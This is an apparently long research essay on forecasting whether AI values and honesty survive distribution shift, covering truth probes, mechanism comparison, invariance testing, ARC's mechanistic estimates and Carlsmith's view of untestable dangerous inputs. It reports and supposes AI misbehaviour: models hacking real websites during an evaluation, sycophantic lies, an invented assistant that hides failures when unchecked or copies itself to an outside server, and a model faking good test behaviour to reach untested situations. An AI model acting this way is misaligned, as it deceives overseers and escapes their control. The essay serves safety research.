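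A conversation can apparently change how a model sets V. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 3. In one, the assistant character explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, a direction for factuality still classified general science questions correctly, but it was reversed for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

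The conversation probably changed the variable's value more than its meaning, because the direction still worked for general facts and the answers on chakras changed along with the readings. The experiment can't settle this, since Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer was in the text and so couldn't test whether the variable caused the answer. They also found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, which suggests that meanings sometimes change too. Clearly labelled fiction had much less effect than role-play, and a 4-billion-weight version of the model changed little.

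A model's output may also depend on something other than the variable that researchers can read most reliably. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, facts within fiction, and ethics. These probes mostly worked on one another's statements but did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the lies, worked on all of them. But steering a smaller model along such a general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, whereas most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened it. The model's answers may therefore not have depended on the general direction, even though it was the best for reading truth across environments. The steering test covered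 only factual questions.

Ying and colleagues found that the angle between two probes' directions explained nearly all the variation in how well a probe transferred from one kind of truth to another (R² = 0.98). In calculating the angle, they gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary most. This method can't forecast transfer to the target situations, because it requires a probe trained on the new kind of truth, and therefore examples that someone has already judged.

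### A stepwise test

Researchers should first settle their account of the mechanism on familiar data. For the coding assistant, they would record where V is, how much changing it affects admissions, and how much weakening of that effect they would tolerate. They would then increase one kind of shift in steps, planting failures so that they know the right answer, and repeat the probe comparison and the interventions at each step. Effects measured on familiar data can't replace these repeated tests, as Li and colleagues' bracket networks showed. If time is short, researchers could follow comparative process tracing and concentrate on the parts of the mechanism most likely to differ.

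The tolerance matters because small experiments can miss large changes. Suppose changing V cuts admissions from 90% to 10%, and researchers measure this with 100 tasks per condition at each of two task lengths. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the effects at the two lengths is then about ±12 percentage points, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the effect stayed the same. With 1,000 tasks per condition, the interval shrinks to about ±4 points.

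Refitting at every step can also mislead researchers, because a large model has so many layers and directions that continued searching will often turn up one that seems to work. Researchers should set aside the largest shifts they can stage and write down their predictions before testing on them. For example, they might use results from tasks of up to half a day to predict that the same intervention, at the same location, will cut admissions by 70 to 85 points in two-day tasks with unfamiliar software. If the cut is only 45 points, their claim of invariance doesn't hold for those tasks. They can use the result to improve their account, but they then need to test the new version on a new shift.

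### How truth representations decay

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2025) is the largest study of how a value-relevant representation changes as inputs become less familiar. The researchers tested ten models from four families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements from four standard datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order to sound like Yoda, translating them into French or Spanish, or negating them, which reverses whether a statement is true.

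They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−average of log P(next piece of text | earlier text)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model gave the pieces of text a typical probability of 1 in 20. The measure was checked on a model whose training data is public. Statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and frequency.

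Unlike most studies of probes, this one trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so it tested whether the model still separated true from false at all, not just whether an old probe still worked. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. The table gives the slopes for the simplest dataset, where a more negative slope means faster decay. The last column uses the probability the model gave to the answer "correct" when asked about the statement.

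| Model | Probe on activations | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods of separating true from false had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original statements and got worse as perplexity rose. Performance fell about four times as steeply on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and it fell no more slowly on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Performance held up better on some subjects, such as sociology, than on others, such as history, but it wasn't consistently more robust on more familiar subjects.

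Two kinds of change didn't fit the trend. Translation damaged the separation without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity doesn't capture every shift that matters. Negation didn't affect the separation in activations. That agrees with *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation and that probes for truth generalise well. Models may therefore handle changes in logical form better than changes in surface form.

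The largest model's results are harder to interpret because its activations showed the fastest decay among the Llama models in the table, while its own answers showed the slowest. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. They also tried only six layers per model, none of them between the 28th and the last eight. A representation that moved to another layer would have looked like one that had decayed. A flat slope can also mislead, because a probe that performs poorly from the start has little room to get worse. The researchers therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUC started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

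If a value depends on a representation that decays, behaviour can fail even though the output still follows V perfectly. Suppose the coding assistant always reports what it represents about a step, and that this representation is right in 97% of cases with familiar error messages and 80% with strange ones. Its reports would be less accurate when the messages are strange, but no less honest. A model that refuses requests only when it represents them as harmful could fail in the same way, although Haller and colleagues didn't test representations of harm. A monitor that reads the same representation would also become unreliable in the situations where the behaviour fails.

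### Whether two models share a mechanism

A successor projection also requires the new model to have the same mechanism as the old one. We need to define "the same", because the parts of two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing mechanisms in five respects: what they do, when they form during training, where they are in the network, how they connect to other parts, and what geometric pattern they make in the weights or activations. Trott considers only a shared function strictly necessary, but agreement in other respects can strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same.

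Trott's test case was attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding piece of text. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine training runs per size, each from a different random starting point. The heads began to form after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every run. Their development over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their positions varied much more, and even in the smallest models the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. A researcher who looked for a mechanism in the same place in a successor model as in its predecessor could easily miss it. However, these heads are among the simplest parts of a language model, and Trott identified them by where they directed attention and did not test their effect on the output.

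Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two models use the same procedure without first describing it. They define two procedures as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If p is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is at least as close, the score is

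congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|.

If the models use the same procedure, the variant should win about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant always wins, the score is 0.

They first checked the method on networks they built by hand to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six procedures, four that sorted the list and two that counted duplicates. Scores were high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, and were about 0.01 between sorting and counting.

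Sun and Toneva then compared trained models on completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve this task in one way and OpenAI's GPT-2 models in another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two small Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

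The results suggest that researchers could sometimes study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one from the same family, but not to a model from a different family, even if it gives the same answers. To use the method on a value such as honesty, researchers would need to know which parts of a model don't matter for it, and nobody knows this. Equivalence also holds only for the inputs compared, here 200 sentences of one type. Two models could be equivalent on familiar inputs and different under shift, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison at each step, as they do for a single model.

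Further training can also change a mechanism within the same model. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In Llama 70B, probes trained on four kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it. Evidence of invariance collected before a round of training may therefore not apply after it.

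### How many shifts are enough

The number of environments in which a mechanism has to be tested depends on how many other explanations there are for its success. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a training method that looks for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every environment. If all the relations are linear, the method succeeds when there are more environments than features whose relation to the answer varies. With ten such features, it needs at least eleven environments. With fewer environments, it relies partly on these features, and a predictor that uses only them can score better in training than the correct one.

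The result is worse for nonlinear models, which include neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can be almost identical to the correct one in all the training environments and still rely on the wrong features in any environment that differs enough. If the misleading correlations reverse in the new environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem concerns training and shows only that such predictors exist, but such a mechanism would also pass any test of invariance confined to the training environments.

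A few well-chosen environments can be enough in simple cases. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a family of environments with two yes-or-no features, in which just two environments determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family, because the misleading relation differs between them. Peters and colleagues point out the opposite extreme, in which all the environments are identical and comparing them can't rule anything out, however many there are.

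Tests on similar shifts provide little more evidence than a single test. If the results of n tests have an average correlation of r with one another, they count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent tests. Tests on twenty kinds of typing error with a correlation of 0.8 would count as 1.2 independent tests, while tests on twenty less similar shifts with a correlation of 0.1 would count as 6.9. For the coding assistant, testing another programming language probably adds less than changing who reads the report, because a mechanism that depends on the reader would pass in every language if the reader stayed the same.

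If a mechanism passes many varied tests, that can support a projection within the family of shifts the tests came from. If researchers pick 20 shifts independently and at random from a defined family and the mechanism passes on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 14% of that family. The calculation doesn't apply to shifts outside the family, and the target situations lie outside any family that humans can stage and judge.

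To go further, researchers need to know why the relation is invariant, because the reason determines what would break it. Consider an invented mechanism in which one attention head finds the record of a failed step and passes it on to the part of the model that writes the report. A head's weights on all the pieces of text must add up to 1. If the record's attention score is 10 higher than that of every other piece, its weight in a text of n pieces is

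e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1).

The head's attention weight is 99.6% for 100 pieces and 95.7% for 1,000, so the mechanism would look almost invariant in tests at those lengths. The weight falls to 69% at 10,000 pieces and 18% at 100,000. Researchers would have little reason to expect this decline from the test results alone, but if they understood the head, they could predict roughly where it would begin. They would also know to check whether the model compensates by raising the score in longer texts or by using other heads.

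## Turning a mechanism into a predicted curve

To predict a value-robustness curve, researchers need a calculation for every important cause of failure, like the one for the invented attention head, plus an allowance for failures that nobody has explained. For a few very small networks, researchers have calculated behaviour directly from the weights.

### Adding up the causes

Let F(s) = 1 − R(s) be the failure rate at shift s. We can split it into

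F(s) = F_A(s) + F_B(s) + … + U(s),

with one term for each known cause and a remainder U(s) for unknown ones. If two causes would each have produced the same failure, as in the example with restated error messages, we count that failure under only one of them. Counting it twice would make the total too high, which is the safer mistake.

The term for a known cause combines the two links in its mechanism, from the situation to the causal variable V and from V to the output:

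F_A(s) = the sum, over every value v, of P(V = v | s) × P(failure | do(V := v)).

Suppose V is whether the coding assistant notices a failed step. At some shift it overlooks 5% of failed steps. It reports success after 80% of those it overlooks and 1% of those it notices. It therefore falsely reports success after 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 1% = 4.95% of failed steps.

Researchers can measure how failure depends on V by intervening on it in familiar tasks. If that relation stays the same at larger shifts, they can reuse the failure rates they measured for each value of V. They still have to extrapolate how often V will take each value, but V may change visibly at shifts where the behaviour still looks fine.

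### A cause that tests barely detect

Consider an invented curve for the coding assistant, with a tested range from s = 0 to s = 5 and a projection to s = 10. Cause A is that the assistant overlooks failed steps in unfamiliar software, which adds 0.4 percentage points of failure per unit of shift. Cause B is that it hides failures when it expects nobody to check, which adds

F_B(s) = 60 / (1 + e^(−2(s − 8))) percentage points.

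This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero at first, rises fastest at s = 8 and levels off at 60.

| Shift s | Cause A | Cause B | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.00% | 1.20% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.15% | 2.15% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 8 | 3.2% | 30% | 33% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 59% | 63% |

In 1,000 tests at s = 5, an evaluator should expect 20 failures if only cause A exists and 21.5 if both do. Chance alone typically moves the count by four or five, so the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart. Even an evaluator who knew cause A's exact failure rate would need about 70,000 tests at s = 5 for a good chance of detecting cause B. Extreme-value forecasting wouldn't help, since it predicts rarer failures at the same shift.

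A straight line through the tested range predicts about 4% failure at s = 10, but the true figure is about 63%. 1,000 tests at s = 7 would have exposed the problem by producing about 100 failures instead of the 28 the line predicts, but nobody can test slightly further out in the target situations.

### The measurement that would reveal it

Suppose cause B acts through a margin inside the model, which is how far the assistant's expectation of being checked exceeds the level at which it starts to hide failures. The average margin is 16 at s = 0 and falls by 2 with each unit of shift. Margins on individual tasks vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The assistant makes a false report in 60% of the tasks where the margin is below zero. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, these assumptions give exactly the formula for F_B(s).

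By s = 5, the average margin has fallen from 16 to 6, though cause B still produces almost no failures. If researchers measured the margin in 100 tasks at each whole-number shift from 0 to 5, a straight line through the averages would reach zero at s = 8, plus or minus about 0.25. With these 600 internal measurements, they could clearly foresee a change that tens of thousands of behavioural tests at s = 5 could only begin to detect.

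The researchers would also have to show that the margin affects the reports. At s = 5, the margin is already below zero in about one task in 400. They could copy its value from those tasks into familiar ones with planted failures and see whether 60% of the reports became false. Copying naturally occurring values reduces the risk of activating a pathway the assistant doesn't normally use.

The forecast also depends on the margin continuing to fall at the same rate. If it levelled off at 2, cause B would never produce more than about 7% failure. Researchers would need to know what the assistant bases its expectation on. If that were the number of named reviewers, for example, they could work out the margin for a project with no reviewers. They would also have to suspect cause B first, perhaps because the assistant's reports changed when they altered its beliefs about its grader.

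### Allowing for what nobody has explained

Some failures will have causes that nobody suspected. Suppose researchers have verified that the intended mechanism is at work in a share m of the cases at some shift, and that the system fails at a rate f in those cases. They know nothing about the rest. If all the other cases fail, we get the highest possible total:

F(s) ≤ m × f + (1 − m).

If none of them fail, the total is m × f.

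| Cases with a verified mechanism (m) | Failure rate in those cases (f) | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 4% | 2.8% | 32.8% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The gap between the lowest and highest totals is always 1 − m, so verifying more cases narrows the predicted range, while a lower failure rate in the verified cases only shifts the range down. In the table, removing every failure from the verified 70% lowers the maximum by less than three points. Bellot and colleagues use the same logic for their interval, which also allows for cases without evidence turning out either way.

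The failure rates of 2% at s = 5 and 4% at s = 10 are those of cause A. A researcher who knew only about cause A, and believed the mechanism verified in 70% of cases at s = 10, would report a maximum failure rate of 32.8%. The true figure is 63%. The formula is correct, so the verification must have been wrong. With a total of 63% and a failure rate of 4% in verified cases, m can't be more than about 39%. The check had evidently passed many tasks in which cause B was active, perhaps because it tested whether the assistant registered the failed step but not whether anything else affected its report.

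The bound is also far too loose for rare disasters. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, researchers would have to verify the mechanism in more than 999,999 of every million cases. A tighter prediction requires a justified estimate for the unexplained part.

### Proofs built on explanations

Researchers can apply the same worst-case reasoning to unexplained parts of a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how small networks work to prove their minimum accuracy.

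They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had a single attention head, which copied what it attended to into the answer. The head gave a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number gets about 53% of the weight even if the other three are all one below it. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of possible inputs.

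The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million inputs. That gives its exact accuracy but soon becomes impossible for longer inputs. A shorter proof uses the structure of the network to show that if it is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation to avoid checking even all of the simple inputs:

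| Type of proof | Proved accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simple inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining parts | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. It leaves out small irregularities in each network, and a proof has to assume worst-case values for them. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a test for any causal explanation of a network, since a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

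The main calculation in the attention head multiplies several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors would combine, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, which would make long proofs unavoidable for large models.

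A proof of this type can cover a distribution shift because researchers can repeat the calculation for a different distribution of inputs. In principle, that would give a guaranteed minimum for R(s) at every s. But the proof requires exact definitions of the inputs and of success. Researchers can define success exactly for finding the largest of four numbers, but they have no exact definition of an honest report on a year's work.

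### Best guesses in place of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their work, is developing such methods, which it calls mechanistic estimates. A mechanistic estimate is a best guess about a network's behaviour, deduced from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a June 2026 overview on its website gives the main rule, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

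ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the rule to a network with n yes-or-no inputs, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations. A rough analysis of the network's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 combinations that someone tries. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 combinations to the others. If someone found a structural reason for the network to output 1 everywhere, the estimate would change to 1. This keeps people from trusting a network that behaves well only on the inputs they check, although it looks perverse as statistics.

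Knowing a network's structure can also make rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers could estimate it from about 3 million samples, whereas direct testing would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate depends on the evidence for independence, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

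ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, a mechanistic method can do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to understand it. ARC aims to find an algorithm that turns such explanations into predictions. The algorithm's estimate of honest reports would fall in situations where the coding assistant hides failures, but an evaluator couldn't learn from the estimate that the assistant was hiding them.

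### Random networks

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They gave the networks random weights, then estimated their average output over random inputs without running them.

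A single unit illustrates the idea. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from random samples would take about 340,000 of them to bring the typical error down to 0.001.

In a whole network, the units depend on one another and their values don't follow exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues describe each layer's values by their cumulants, which are the averages, variances and covariances, followed by measures of increasingly fine departures from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Tracking more cumulants takes more computing but, if the layers are wide enough, makes the estimate more accurate.

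For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions needed about a thousandth as much computation as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and a tenth to a hundredth as much when there were four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

The method's advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a network's output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. The typical error was under 30% even when that probability was around one in 570,000, at which 5,695 samples would almost always contain no such event.

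Mechanistic estimation is harder for trained networks than for random ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make certain subtle departures from a bell curve very important, so a method that ignores them may fail. The method would need a way to identify which departures to track. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd are running a contest to find better estimates for random networks, because existing methods break down as networks get deeper. They describe doing the same for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

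### A curve derived from ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, for researchers to try to explain completely. One network, with ten weights, is trained to identify the second largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which is simply the smaller one. ARC showed that its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and come from the weights. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the input falls in.

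The network would never be wrong if a₀ and a₁ were equal in the two regions where x₀ and x₁ are close. In fact they differ there by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are within about 0.05% of each other, and only when they are in one particular order. For independent numbers from a standard bell curve, this gives an error rate of

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000,

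which is very close to the rate that ARC measured.

We can extend this calculation to distribution shifts. Multiplying both numbers by a million has no effect on the error rate, because it multiplies a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ by a million too and leaves its sign the same. Now suppose that the gap between the numbers becomes k times smaller while their sum keeps the same distribution. The error rate is then

F(k) = arctan(k / 4,096) / π.

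| How many times smaller the gap is (k) | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.008% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 38% |

An evaluator who tested 1,000 unshifted inputs would usually find no errors, and so would have no trend to extend. The weights give the whole curve, including which kind of shift is harmless, because the explanation accounts for the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

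That level of understanding is very hard to achieve in larger networks, and recognising much of a network's algorithm is not enough to calculate how often it will fail. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Another network, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute, such as the largest number so far. ARC used those ideas to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but still couldn't use them to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. It would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

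### Christiano's two bets

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, explains why he has returned to lead ARC and what its programme assumes. He describes two bets.

One hypothesis is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls collect on one side of the table, for example, mathematicians expect there to be a reason, and in nearly every such case someone has eventually found it. Nobody can yet find such explanations for large language models. Christiano can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a type of mathematics problem, but he can't predict the rate by analysing the network. He thinks it "very likely" that such models have explanations too, because he regards them as more complex than other computations but not fundamentally different.

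The other bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians could explain by hand many of the surprising phenomena they discovered by hand. Training finds a network's behaviour through an automatic search, so ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanation. In one version of its conjecture, explaining a network takes about as long as training it. Christiano puts the odds that this bet is right at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

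If both bets succeeded, researchers could predict when a model's accuracy would fall under a distribution shift. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. An explanation of why the model was accurate in training would include that belief, so the predicted accuracy would drop in situations where the model lacked it.

ARC's June 2026 overview identifies several missing pieces. A forecast needs a description of the inputs, which ARC would learn from real data. ARC accepts sampling here because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data that way. There are no data for target situations, so the forecast would depend on assumptions about what they contain. It also needs a definition of failure precise enough to calculate with, which ARC has spent little time on recently. The overview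 adds that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

The finished weights may also not be enough to forecast the curve. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond what it does. If a network's weights hid its procedure in a similar way, researchers might never recover that procedure after training. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. An outside evaluator who received only the final model would lack that record and might be unable to produce the forecast.

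The failure to explain a network with 432 weights is evidence against the second bet, though ARC hopes to replace such manual analysis with an automatic search. Some large companies have also moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey mainly cites urgent needs, so the change is only weak evidence about whether complete explanations can be found. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

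## Reaching superhuman situations

Suppose researchers derive a curve from the coding assistant's mechanism without using data from the largest shifts they can stage, and the curve then correctly predicts how the assistant behaves under those shifts. That result supports extending the curve to similar shifts. But superhuman situations may not be similar, because whatever stops people from staging or judging them could also change how the assistant behaves.

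### Generalisation without room for mistakes

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance to escape human control. The input is the AI's whole situation, including its tools and history. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would reject such a chance, because a genuine test would create the danger, and a full loss of control would leave no second attempt. Developers therefore face the problem of generalisation without room for mistakes, because they have to train and test on safe inputs and then get good behaviour on dangerous ones the first time.

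This problem is narrower than projecting a whole value-robustness curve, because it concerns only catastrophic disobedience on the dangerous inputs a system will actually meet. It is also stricter, since a single failure could be irreversible. Each new set of dangerous inputs brings another first attempt. If a system declines one opportunity to disobey, that is some evidence that the developers' method works, but Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might decline because it expects a better one later.

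Five difficulties make the problem worse. Evaluators may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, for example when a system takes many complicated actions in a field they don't understand, and training may then reward lies or cheating they missed. Even when developers recognise bad behaviour, they may be unable to train it away, as with prompts that get round current models' safety training. Some safe inputs are unavailable, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. Others, such as tasks that take many months, are too expensive to use often. Safe inputs also become scarcer as systems improve, since a system skilled enough at manipulation, for example, could be dangerous just to talk to.

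The fourth difficulty is that the system may be trying to mislead its developers. Researchers would like to argue that because a system trained on situations A behaved well in new situations B, it will also behave well in situations C, which they can't test. But a system that wants to reach C, and knows that its developers can test only A and B, has a reason to behave well in B whatever it would do in C. If a sincere system would pass the tests in B 98% of the time and a deceptive one 97%, a pass barely changes the odds that the system is sincere.

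The last difficulty is opacity. Researchers who can't follow a system's reasoning have a harder time predicting its behaviour and overcoming the other four difficulties.

### Trusting someone without a test

Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. People base such predictions on how a person has behaved in other situations and on their experience of people in general, without scanning anyone's brain.

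Nobody has comparable experience of AI minds, but researchers can study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study Bob. They can put the same system through a huge range of situations, isolate what triggers a bad response, and see how each change in training affects its whole pattern of behaviour. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where we trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to refuse an option to take over the world. He adds that this comparison isn't the standard that ultimately matters, since a human might accept.

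His case for combining behavioural study with transparency tools, which reveal how a system thinks, depends on developers first getting the system to follow instructions reliably on safe inputs, with accurate judges, and making sure that it isn't faking. The system might then still fail on dangerous inputs, but it won't be hiding the reasons. Researchers can therefore study how it handles other unfamiliar situations and expect informative results.

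Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI trained never to press a button that would give it more computing power, though pressing it would help with almost any task. The developers have never tested the AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. But they left fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then tested the AI with them, and it never pressed the button. So they reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans.

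The prediction is convincing because we have no reason to think that a user's favourite team affects whether the AI presses the button. But a real opportunity to gain power could easily affect whether an AI tries to gain it. Carlsmith accepts that the shifts researchers can study safely may leave out what matters about the dangerous shift. He expects that a deep understanding of how AI systems think would greatly extend the range of situations researchers can predict, but he leaves open whether behavioural study and transparency together would be enough. That depends partly on what changes between the situations researchers can study safely and the dangerous one, and on whether they can get internal evidence about each change in advance.

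### New options

A system may behave well only because it has never had anything to gain from behaving badly. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its models, describes an evaluation that unintentionally gave the company's models internet access. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and that it couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Developers can add tests in response to an incident only if the incident is recoverable.

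In an invented example, the coding assistant could copy itself to an outside server. It values this at G, has an aversion A to breaking the rule against it, and believes that an attempt would succeed with probability p. It makes the attempt if

p × G > A.

If security is visibly tight in every test, p might never exceed 1%. Perfect behaviour then shows only that A is at least 0.01 × G. If A is actually 0.1 × G, the assistant will break the rule once p passes 10%. An assistant that would never copy itself, whatever the chance of success, would have the same test record.

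Researchers could use internal evidence to tell the two assistants apart. They would find the variable for p, keep the real barriers in place, and raise p by copying in its value from a task where the assistant is confident of success. If the assistant still refused at every value of p, researchers would have a reason to expect it to refuse a real opportunity.

Carlsmith suggests a similar approach, in which researchers directly change how a model represents the world instead of building an elaborate fake environment. Some situations are nearly impossible to fake. For example, RSA-2048 is a published number that nobody is known to have factored. An AI could check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors, and treat a correct one as evidence that it was no longer in a present-day test. Testers can't supply the factors, but with good enough tools they might make the model represent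 the check as having succeeded.

For a fixed model, researchers can collect this evidence beforehand, provided the model already represents the option and its prospects. But the intervention may leave other signs of a test in place or activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on fake opportunities to reveal a system that is hiding its intentions.

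### Concepts that humans lack

To locate a causal variable, researchers first propose a high-level model in terms they understand, but a superhuman system may think partly in terms they don't. For example, the assistant might manage software so complex that the assistant sorts outcomes into categories that don't match "succeeded" and "failed". The old variable for failure might still exist but have little influence on the assistant's reports. It might also be unclear what would count as an honest report in ordinary words.

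Researchers can measure how much of the behaviour the known variables leave unexplained, even if they can't name what is missing. Suppose that swapping all the known variables together changes the assistant's report as predicted in 95% of ten-minute tasks but only 60% of two-day tasks. Something else must then affect the report in many of the longer tasks. This test can warn researchers in advance only about concepts the model already uses in tasks that people can stage, not about concepts that a successor has yet to learn.

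Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect current methods to produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training. Those drives, they argue, would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or an unfamiliar situation. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that models learn human concepts such as honesty early, from human writing, and that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside them. He concedes that this evidence is selective.

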